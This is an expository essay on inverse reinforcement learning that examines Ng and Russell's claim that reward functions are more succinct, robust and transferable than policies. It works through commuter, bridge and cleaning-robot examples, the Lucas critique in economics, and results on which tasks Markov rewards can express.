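# Reward Functions as Transferable Task Descriptions, and the Case for Inferring Them from Demonstrations

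## Rewards, policies and the origin of the claim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. The reward function defines this reward by assigning a number to each state of the agent's world, or to each combination of state and action. A designer normally writes this function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour of someone who already does the task well.

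The standard argument for IRL has two parts. The first is that a reward function defines a task better than any description of how to carry it out, and in particular that it still applies in new surroundings. This claim goes back to a remark by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. The second part is that reward functions are hard to write, so it is easier to infer one by watching an expert.

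### The Markov decision process

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines a standard MDP as consisting of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A commuter's drive home illustrates all five.

The states are the situations she can be in: at the office, in the queue at the bridge, on the ring road, at home. The actions are her choices, which at the office are the bridge and the ring road. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Suppose each time step is ten minutes. The bridge gets her home in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves her in the queue, where she has an even chance of getting home in each further step. The ring road always takes two steps. "Markov" means that these probabilities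 depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

Her reward is −1 for each step she spends away from home and 0 for each step at home. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as an immediate one.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Take the bridge" is one. The value function gives the total future reward, discounted in this way, that she can expect from each state under a given policy and given dynamics. The Bellman equation ties these values together: a state is worth the reward received there plus the discounted value, on average, of whatever state comes next. For the best possible policy it reads

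V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where s is the current state, a an action, s′ a possible next state and P the dynamics, and the sum runs over all the next states.

Being on the ring road is worth −1. Being in the queue is worth V = −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, which gives about −1.82. From the office, taking the bridge is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−1.82), or about −1.33, and taking the ring road is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, so she should take the bridge.

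If roadworks raise the chance of a queue from 0.2 to 0.8, the bridge's value drops to about −2.31, and the ring road, still at −1.9, becomes the better choice. The old policy is now wrong and the old values are out of date, but she still wants to be at home, so the reward function doesn't need to change.

The reward at the office did not affect her choice, because she receives it whichever road she takes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows this for any reward that depends on the state alone. The current reward cancels out, so the best action is the one whose next states have the highest expected value. A policy therefore depends on both the reward and the dynamics, and a record of the policy alone does not separate the two.

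Arora and Doshi allow a reward function to depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. Any of these forms would work for the commuter.

### Copying the expert, or inferring a reward

Suppose nobody has written the reward down, but a learner can observe demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or a program. The direct approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the expert's action in each state without inferring the purpose of those actions. A clone of the commuter therefore learns to take the bridge and keeps taking it after the roadworks.

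IRL tries to infer the purpose of an expert's behavior. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the learner has the MDP without its reward function, along with either the expert's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward function that best explains the expert's behavior. It can then use that reward function to compute a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Russell gave an everyday example in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and end up apparently happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what people value in the morning.

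Economists and psychologists have a similar idea, revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on preference elicitation mostly looks at single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them, in which an action may be worth taking only for what it makes possible many steps later. For example, people grind coffee beans mainly so that they can make coffee.

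### Forerunners in control theory

The inverse problem is older than its present name. Control engineers, who design the rules that steer aircraft and regulate machinery, call a policy a control law. Instead of maximising a reward, they minimise a performance index, which is in effect a reward with its sign reversed. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem and worked back to the criterion that would produce the policy. Their ten-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation solved some simple cases.

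Later authors more often treat Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), published a year afterwards, as the starting point. It posed the "Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory", which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. Kalman solved the problem completely for a narrow class of systems, with linear and unchanging dynamics, a linear control law, a single control variable, measurable states and a quadratic loss. A stable law in this class is optimal for some such index if and only if its return difference (one plus the gain around the feedback loop) has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. This means that the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the system's components. Some stable control laws fail this condition, so an observer would be wrong to assume that every stable law is optimal for some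 index of this kind.

The restrictions were needed because asking which criterion a control system optimizes is meaningful only when the allowed criteria are limited. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, pointed out that with a free choice of loss function one can declare any control system optimal, even an unstable one.

Kalman hoped to find properties that all optimal control laws share. Obermayer and Muckler, in a contractor's report for NASA, were interested in human operators. Engineers had long thought that a trained operator behaves as if optimising something, but could not say what, and Obermayer and Muckler wanted to compute this criterion from the operator's behaviour. They describe an earlier study in which Leonard used a computer to vary the parameters of mathematical models of human operators, and concluded that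 trained people often come close to the smallest mean square tracking error that human limits allow. Obermayer and Muckler's own data were inconclusive, and some of the existing models of human operators fitted the theory badly.

They also criticised ordinary design practice. Optimal control theory requires a performance index, but engineers seldom knew which one they wanted, so they tried one after another until the resulting behaviour looked good. The report calls this "cut-and-try", and quotes two engineers who admitted that the real criterion was the judgement they applied along the way. Both later motives for IRL, scientific and practical, were therefore on record by 1965.

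The older term "inverse optimal control" now has more than one meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it as a synonym for IRL, while Arora and Doshi use it for learning the expert's mapping from states to actions, which is closer to behaviour cloning. Kalman's definition supports the encyclopedia's usage.

### From Russell's question to Ng and Russell's phrase

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem to machine learning, in the proceedings of a conference on computational learning theory. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the problem as determining an agent's reward function from its behaviour over time and a model of its environment.

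Arora and Doshi report that Russell proposed IRL partly as a source of computational models of human and animal behaviour. His reason was that a scientist who models an animal as a reinforcement learner has to supply a reward function, but does not know the animal's in advance. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A bee may weigh nectar against distance and danger, and a biologist who set those weights by hand would be assuming what the study is meant to find out.

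Russell's other reason, according to Arora and Doshi, was that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy, because even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make the policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it. Such a change does not affect the reward function.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the claim its lasting wording in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that the reward, not the policy, gives "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the line in full and applies it to self-driving cars. The three adjectives describe different properties. Succinctness is about length, and the rules of chess define winning in a few lines, while a policy for chess has to cover every position. Robustness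 is about small disturbances of the kind Russell had in mind, and transferability is about larger changes, to another agent or environment. None of the three follows from the others, and even succinctness depends on the task. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is a complete policy for a thermostat, and is probably shorter than any accurate account of how the householder trades comfort against fuel bills.

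Ng and Russell took the statement as a premise and did not set out to prove it. The McGill slides label it a "presupposition". According to its abstract, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gives three algorithms for choosing one. The two uses named in the abstract are acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Neither use, as stated, involves a change of environment.

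Researchers have nevertheless long used the phrase as motivation, though not always in full. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens with it and keeps "succinct" and "transferable" but, like the McGill slides, omits "robust".

"Transfer" has two nearly opposite meanings in reinforcement learning. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as one particular reward function within a given MDP, so moving to a new task changes the reward but not the dynamics. In Ng and Russell's phrase, and in everything below, transfer means keeping the same reward when the dynamics change.

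### Two claims that are easy to run together

The case for IRL rests on the claims that a reward function is the right thing to carry to a new environment and that inferring one from demonstrations takes less work than having a designer specify it. Arora and Doshi rightly list these as separate needs that IRL serves, since either claim could be true without the other.

The transfer claim can be true even when the cost claim is false. The program that learned to play Atari video games, which Russell discusses in the Quanta interview, used the on-screen score as its reward, so no one had to watch an expert to discover that a high score was the aim. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) makes a similar point about finance, where the costs and rewards are "grounded in real things" and learning from behaviour is not obviously sensible. A trading firm whose market has changed may do very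 well to keep the measure of profit it got from its accountants and retrain everything else.

Other tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Parr gives the example of riding a bicycle, which many people can demonstrate although almost nobody can specify what they are optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how to trade one desirable thing off against another. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This saves the designer work and may be enough for a robot that will only ever operate in one warehouse, but it gives the learner nothing it can safely take to a second warehouse.

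Even if both claims are true, the case for IRL also requires the reward a learner infers to be as portable as the expert's actual reward. Russell's argument about noise concerns the actual reward, but Arora and Doshi move to the inferred one without comment when they say that a learned reward would simply need extending to any new states. This step is unsafe because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An observer who sees the commuter take the bridge every evening might infer that she likes crossing water. That reward predicts her route perfectly until the roadworks begin, when it wrongly predicts that she will join the queue. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more guarded, contrasting a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it came from, with a reward that can "in principle" transfer to dynamics the learner has never seen.

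## Why a reward function can outlast a change in the environment

The commuter's reward function stayed valid through the roadworks because a Markov decision process defines the reward function and the dynamics separately, so either can change without the other. Together they determine the value function and the best policy exactly, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. When the dynamics change, a planner can therefore keep the reward function and recompute the value function and policy.

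*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally defines this idea. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every one of them, the best policy for that reward has a suboptimality of at most ε, measured by the expert's true reward. The paper's example is a reward learned from one car in one city and reused for another car in another city. It follows from the definition that the expert's true reward transfers everywhere with ε = 0, because the best policy for the true reward has no suboptimality when measured by that same reward. In practice, the true reward may not stay the same, and it may not be possible to use it in the new environment.

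### A bridge and a detour

A traveller wants to reach a town that is two steps away by a bridge and four by a detour. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arrival gives +10 and ends the trip. With no discounting, the total reward is 10 − 2 = 8 by the bridge and 10 − 4 = 6 by the detour, so an expert who knows the roads always takes the bridge.

Then the bridge closes. Anyone who tries to cross it stays at the start and still loses 1 point for the step. A clone of the expert tries the bridge at every step, so its total after ten steps is −10. The best possible total is now 6, which leaves the clone 16 points short, and the gap grows by 1 with every further step.

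Carrying over the expert's value table would not help at first, because the table still ranks the bridge (8) above the detour (6). Adding an up-to-date map does not correct this immediately. Suppose the traveller knows the bridge is closed and looks one step ahead, using the old values for wherever she would be next. Trying the bridge gives a reward of −1 and leaves her at the start, whose old value is 8, so the bridge appears to be worth 7, still more than the detour. She has to repeat the calculation, using the latest value of the start each time, before the ranking changes.

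| | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Old value table | 8 | 6 |
| After one update | 7 | 6 |
| After two updates | 6 | 6 |
| After three updates | 5 | 6 |

Each figure for the bridge is the larger number in the row above, minus 1. The final 5 is the value of wasting one step at the bridge and then taking the detour. The 1 is the step cost, which comes from the reward function. The old value table can therefore be repaired, but only by someone who has the reward function or keeps receiving the reward after each failed attempt.

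A planner with the reward function and the new map chooses the detour and collects 6. But the reward function contains no information about the closure. If the traveller has to discover it by trying the bridge once, she collects only 5.

### Succinct, robust and transferable, taken separately

The closed bridge example concerns only transferability, and a milder fault gives a different result for robustness. Suppose the bridge stays open but each attempt to get onto it fails with probability p. She then needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so the route is worth 9 − 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the route is worth 7, which is still more than the detour, and the two are equal only at p = 2/3. The copied policy therefore stays optimal through quite a large disturbance, although the old value of 8 is wrong for any p above zero.

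Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an optimal agent in an ordinary MDP typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice does not vary smoothly with the dynamics. The best action stays the same until another overtakes it, and then the policy switches completely. How fragile a copied policy is therefore depends on how far behind the second-best action was. This qualifies Russell's argument, as Arora and Doshi report it, that even a slight change in the noise is likely to make a policy unusable.

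*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence that a reward function can be more succinct than a policy. It tested its algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in, and was zero in about 90% of them. So the reward could be specified with 64 numbers, while a full policy needed an entry for each of the 16,384 cells. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in cells where it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations.

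A policy can also be short. The experiment included two short policies, each with one rule per block. They did better than plain copying when demonstrations were scarce, but they never reached the expert's performance because one rule per block is too coarse to express what the expert does. The short reward did not have this limit, because the planner could compute a different action for every cell.

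This saving depended on the algorithm already having the division into blocks and an exact solver for the grid, so the 64 numbers fully described the task only when combined with a model of the world. All the demonstrations and tests also took place in the same grid, so the result supports the claim that reward functions are succinct but does not test whether they are transferable. The same paper mentions a parallel from the study of movement, where the single principle of minimising jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) helps explain how primates move their limbs.

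A reward function can be compact and still fail to transfer to a new environment. Atkeson and Schaal, whose earlier work the paper discusses, had a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory by penalising the squared distance from it. That reward works well, but only for tasks where the aim is to reproduce the trajectory. It would fail on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different each time. The equivalent for the traveller would be a reward for staying on the expert's route. After the closure, a planner maximising that reward would keep her waiting at the bridge. To remain useful after such a change, the reward has to express the purpose of the route.

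### The same argument in economics

Economists made this argument well before IRL was named. By the 1970s, governments were using large econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past data, to simulate the effects of new taxes or higher inflation. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these equations summarise the decision rules of households and firms, who choose those rules to suit their circumstances, including government policy. If policy changes, people revise their rules, and the fitted equations stop holding.

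Economists use "policy" to mean what the government does, but in reinforcement learning terms, the government's policy is part of the environment, and the policies are the decision rules of firms and households.

Lucas analysed an investment tax credit, which lowers a firm's tax bill when it buys equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such measures by treating every tax change as permanent. A credit meant to counter a recession is temporary by design, and a firm that expects it to end has a reason to buy this year instead of next. Lucas therefore modelled firms that maximise their expected after-tax receipts when a credit switches on and off with known probabilities. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, a frequent but always brief credit has about seven times the effect of one that firms expect to last. For a more realistic credit, off for five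 years on average and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought this ratio was probably somewhat too high, because his model assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.

In this calculation, the firm's objective stays fixed and only the expected life of the credit changes. Lucas derives a new decision rule from the same objective, just as one would replan around the closed bridge.

Lucas's example of inflation and output shows how an observed rule can mix people's preferences with features of their environment. Sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so they have to guess how much of a price rise is a real gain. Their output responds to an unexpected rise in the general price level with strength θβ. β reflects technology and people's willingness to shift work from one period to another. θ is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative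 prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If σ² then triples, θ drops to one quarter and the response halves, even though nobody's tastes have changed. An economist who measured only the product θβ would have mistaken it for a fixed trade-off between inflation and output.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different government policy. Similarly, a cloned policy may predict every action the expert takes in the original environment, but this is no evidence that it will do so after the environment changes.

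Cao and colleagues apply the critique to IRL. They argue that in many applications an observer needs the specific reward that people face, not just one that fits their observed behaviour, to predict what they will do in a changed environment. A reward that merely fits may fail for the same reason as the econometric equations, even though it is not a decision rule.

### What reuse takes for granted

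The two-road example assumes that the traveller wants the same things after the closure as before. Lucas likewise expected β to be reasonably stable over time. Macroeconomists later built dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which were meant to meet his critique. Their basic parameters describe preferences and technology, so they should not change when policy does. But Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found that most of these parameters drift, including those for people's habits and for how labour supply responds to wages. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a DSGE model on US data and found strong evidence that its parameters changed within the sample. The parameters for how firms and households set prices moved together with inflation.

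People's tastes may really have changed over those decades. The modellers may also have treated a decision rule as a fixed feature of the world, as the pricing result suggests. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez think that result casts doubt on Calvo models, in which each firm gets the chance to change its price with a fixed probability. A real firm can choose how often to reprice, and it has more reason to reprice often when inflation is high. Similarly, a supposed reward function can contain part of a policy, and that part will go out of date like any other policy.

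A reward can also contain information about the old dynamics. Cao and colleagues observe that, in a fixed environment, a reward that depends on the next state adds no generality, because one can replace it with its average for each state and action. But calculating that average requires the dynamics. When the traveller is already on the bridge, the action "step off at the far end" loses 1 point and gains 10, so its averaged reward is 9. Suppose the barrier is then moved from the near end to the far end. A planner that still uses the averaged reward will credit her with 9 points for every failed attempt. Over ten steps, she would walk onto the bridge, push against the barrier nine times and score 80 without arriving. The original rule, which gives the 10 points only on arrival, is correct wherever the barrier is.

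Reusing a reward function also requires the states to keep their meaning. The driving simulation in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* included the distance to the closest car in the same lane as a feature. Suppose someone penalises gaps of less than two car lengths and then reuses that reward on an icy road. The program can still compute the gap, but the same gap is less safe. A penalty on collisions transfers better, because a planner that has the new braking distances can work out the longer gap required.

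New states raise a related problem because somebody has to decide how the reward extends to them. If a ferry opens that reaches the town in one step, the traveller's reward function gives that trip a total of 9, and a planner will choose it over every road. The rule that subtracts 1 for each step automatically covers the ferry, but nobody considered boats when writing it, and the traveller may hate them.

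*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a designer's reward as evidence about the true objective, interpreted in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The agent then plans cautiously in new environments, and the paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce the harmful side effects of a badly specified reward. A cautious planner might keep the traveller on the detour, whose value of 6 is well established, until someone has asked her about ferries. If she turns out to like them, she will have got 3 less than she could have.

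Finally, someone has to redo the optimisation. With two roads this takes three lines of arithmetic, but in a large problem it may be the step that takes the most computation. The time to solve an MDP is polynomial in the number of states, as Arora and Doshi note, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A robot arm with seven joints, each in one of 100 positions, already has 10¹⁴ states.

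An agent without a model of the new dynamics has to learn from experience, which can require a lot of data. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) note that DQN, a game-playing system from the mid-2010s, needed 200 million samples to learn its policies. In their view, needing this many samples rules out reinforcement learning in many realistic settings. One way to reduce the number of real samples is Sutton's Dyna design, in which the agent learns a model of its environment as it acts and uses it to plan, so that simulated experience supplements real experience.

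A textbook experiment by Sutton and Barto puts Dyna agents in almost the same position as the traveller. IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning* describes a maze in which the shortest route to the goal closes partway through and a longer one opens. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout that reproduces the results, places the change after 1,000 of the 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q+, a version with a bonus for exploring, performed better than plain Dyna-Q both before and after the change. The right reward and a planner were therefore not enough, because the agents also had to find the new opening.

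In a companion task from the handout, the change opens a shortcut. This is harder to notice than a closure. The old route works as well as before, so an agent that has stopped exploring gets no sign that it could do better.

### Policies that adapt

The transfer argument compares a reward with a policy that cannot respond to the change, but many policies can. If a sign at the start shows whether the bridge is open, a policy that takes the bridge when it is open and the detour when it is closed scores 8 or 6 respectively, without replanning. Without a sign, a policy with memory can try the bridge once and take the detour if it is still at the start, which scores 8 when the bridge is open and 5 when it is closed.

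The designer can include the condition of the bridge in the state. The closure is then an event within a larger MDP whose dynamics have not changed, so a policy for the larger MDP still applies when the bridge closes. Whether something counts as a change in the environment therefore depends partly on how much the designer included in the description of the environment.

Lucas recommended a similar remedy for economics. He proposed describing government policy as explicit rules and estimating how people's decision rules change with them. He thought this could work where people understand the changes in policy rules, since past data would then show how they respond. He considered it difficult, perhaps impossible, for the 1962 investment tax credit, because the credit was new and nobody could say what rule firms had thought the government was following.

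An adaptive policy has to be prepared in advance for changes that someone has foreseen. If each of ten roads may be open or closed, there are 1,024 possible conditions. A planner with a map and a reward function can handle whichever one occurs, whereas a policy must be trained on enough of them to handle the rest. Behaviour cloning needs demonstrations under different conditions, and an expert who has always found a bridge open will not have demonstrated the detour around it.

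Training by reinforcement learning across many environments avoids the need for those demonstrations, but it requires a reward that is valid in every training environment. The designer then relies on reward transfer during training instead of after deployment. This can be sensible when a controller must act quickly. The driving simulation mentioned earlier ran at ten steps a second, and a controller working at that speed may have no time to replan when conditions change.

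The trained policy also depends on how often each condition occurred in training. Suppose there is no sign, and the bridge is open with probability q. Trying the bridge first is worth 8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 3q on average, which beats the detour only if q is above one third. A policy trained where the bridge is usually open will learn to try it first. If closures later become the norm, that habit will waste a step on most trips, and correcting it will require learning or planning again with the reward. Training on a wider range of conditions makes such surprises rarer but takes more data and computation. Large general-purpose policies take this approach furthest. The ferry would still be difficult for a policy trained only on roads, and its designer would have no explicit penalty for boats to inspect or correct.

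## Which tasks a reward function can and cannot describe

Ng and Russell's remark assumes that a task has a reward function. Sutton made this assumption explicit in his reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis fails for some task, there is no reward function to transfer to a new environment or infer from demonstrations.

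*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, the kind that most reinforcement learning uses. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

### Three ways to state a task

To test whether a reward captures a task, we need a description of the task that doesn't mention reward. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can state her task in three ways.

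- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward captures the set if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the start state than every other policy. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie for best.
- **An ordering of policies.** In a grid that contains a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" does not say whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. An ordering can.
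- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty.

In each case there are tasks that no Markov reward captures, and one such task needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot cleans the hall and then the kitchen. It can sweep or mop each room, and Alice wants it to sweep one room and mop the other. Let a and b be the rewards for sweeping and mopping the hall, and c and d the discounted rewards for sweeping and mopping the kitchen.

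| Hall | Kitchen | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | a + d | Yes |
| Mop | Sweep | b + c | Yes |
| Sweep | Sweep | a + c | No |
| Mop | Mop | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. If she makes the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones tie with them.

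A looser task may be expressible. If Alice objects only to mopping both rooms, she can assign a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping. Without discounting, sweeping both rooms then earns 2, doing one of each earns 1, and mopping both earns 0. Every acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable one, but this reward fails the stricter version because the three acceptable policies do not all earn the same total.

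The proofs by Abel and colleagues contain a more general explanation. Under any reward, one can get from any policy to the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without losing value. So if the starting policy is acceptable, every policy on that route must be too. But any single change to "sweep the hall, mop the kitchen" produces an unacceptable policy. The same argument rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the robot's position, because getting from "always left" to "always up" involves policies that mix the two.

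To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by a reward function, and the share of these sets was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People do not choose tasks at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real designer would have this problem.

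Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any reward function describes a given task, and find one if it exists. This works because each comparison between policies is a linear constraint on the rewards. It requires that the rewards can take any value. If they are limited to a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard.

### One reward for several environments

For transfer, one reward has to capture the task in every environment where the designer will use it. Abel and colleagues show that the linear program extends to this case. As long as the environments share the same states and actions, the designer can pool their constraints, and the program finds a common reward if there is one.

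A task may have no single state-only reward that works across environments, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The proof uses two environments with opposite controls. A robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, and has a red button and a green button. The acceptable policy is to press red in the kitchen and green in the hall. In building X, red makes the robot stay and green makes it change rooms, so this policy takes the robot to the kitchen and keeps it there. A reward of 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall captures the task. In building Y the buttons are swapped, so the same policy takes the robot to the hall and the reward has to be reversed, which means no state-only reward works in both buildings.

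Abel and colleagues overstate the limits on transfer when they conclude that Alice needs to know exactly which environment Bob will be in. Their proof covers only state-only rewards, though they suspect that similar cases exist for other forms. In this example, a reward of 1 for pressing red in the kitchen or green in the hall, and 0 for the wrong button, works in both buildings, but it does so by writing the policy into the reward. If Alice actually wanted a robot in the kitchen, the state-only reward from building X was already right, and it was the list of acceptable policies that failed to transfer.

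Whether a reward function can describe a task therefore depends largely on whether the task is a way of behaving or a result. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from results. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The environment determines which histories can occur, but it is not part of the goal.

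### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The proof checker Lean 4 has verified the theorem. Four of the conditions are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to show when a person's choices maximise expected utility.

| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two gambles can be ranked or judged equally good | Justice and mercy, with no common measure |
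| Transitivity | The rankings contain no cycles | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles equally with a third does not change their ranking | A limit on average risk |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety first, however small the danger |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories cannot reverse their ranking | One room swept and the other mopped |

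None of the conditions refers to the dynamics, so the resulting reward ranks policies correctly in any environment with the same observations and actions. This nearly proves Ng and Russell's premise for goals that meet the conditions. However, the discount factor must be transferred along with the reward. In the theorem, it also comes from the preferences and may vary from step to step.

The four older conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort. It pays the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But computing it may require a record of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for that record. If u is utility, t a step, and A and B two possible continuations, it requires

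u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. The earlier step can shrink the difference between the continuations, or erase it, but cannot change its sign. The cleaning robot's task violates this, because mopping the kitchen is better after sweeping the hall and worse after mopping it.

Limits on risk break independence. Suppose a courier wants to save time but must keep her average accident risk at or below 1% per trip. The slow road is safe, while the fast road saves 5 minutes and has a 2% risk. Always taking the fast road exceeds the limit, so always taking the slow road is better. If she mixes each plan half and half with the slow road, the slow plan stays the same, but the fast plan now has a 1% risk, within the limit, and saves 2.5 minutes on average, so it is now better.

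Continuity fails when one aim has absolute priority. If a courier will not accept any extra danger to save time, the courier prefers a safe, fast trip to a safe, slow one, but prefers the safe, slow trip to any gamble that includes an accident. No probability of an accident then makes the courier indifferent between the slow trip and a gamble on the fast one.

Completeness is harder to judge, since a designer can always force a ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward can encode only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values.

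Bowling and colleagues treat the broken conditions partly as a fault in the goals. Under a limit on average risk, whether the courier may take the fast road today depends on what she would have done in circumstances that never arose, and they find it hard to see why a goal should work like that. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, concludes instead that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. His reading is more useful to a designer, because the courier company has to comply with a regulator's limit even if that limit may be an odd thing to want for its own sake.

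Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most risk-sensitive tasks, or most modal tasks. A modal task concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is staying able to return to base.

### Memory, limits and several rewards

When only the fifth condition fails, the natural fix is to add memory to the state. If one extra bit in the robot's state in the kitchen records whether it swept or mopped the hall, Alice can give a reward of 1 for doing the other job. For "always move in the same direction", the state needs to include the direction of the first move, and the reward can then penalise any departure from it on a grid of any size.

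Adding information to the state also lets a reward function describe some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further 0 or 1. Suppose the two random values are equally likely, and the objective is the average total minus k times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the random value always gives a total of 1, which is better when k exceeds 2. The agent has to remember the random value to do this. If the state includes that value, a reward of 1 for finishing with a total of 1 is sufficient.

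A reward machine organises this kind of memory as a small diagram of stages, where events move the agent from one stage to the next and the reward depends on the stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task where an agent must collect gold or platinum and then reach a marketplace, while avoiding traps. The agent earns 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing for visiting places in the wrong order. The machine only has to track which metal the agent is carrying, and standard learning algorithms then work again. The description should also work on a new map, provided that the agent can still recognise gold, platinum, traps and markets.

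The memory a task needs can become large, though. One short rule might describe a list of errands to be done in any order, but the state has to record which are finished, so each extra errand doubles the number of states. Ordinary reward machines also have a fixed number of stages, so they cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them with a language that can express counting and conditions with parameters. A reward that depends on the whole history can describe far more tasks, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so the reward loses most of the succinctness that Ng and Russell claimed.

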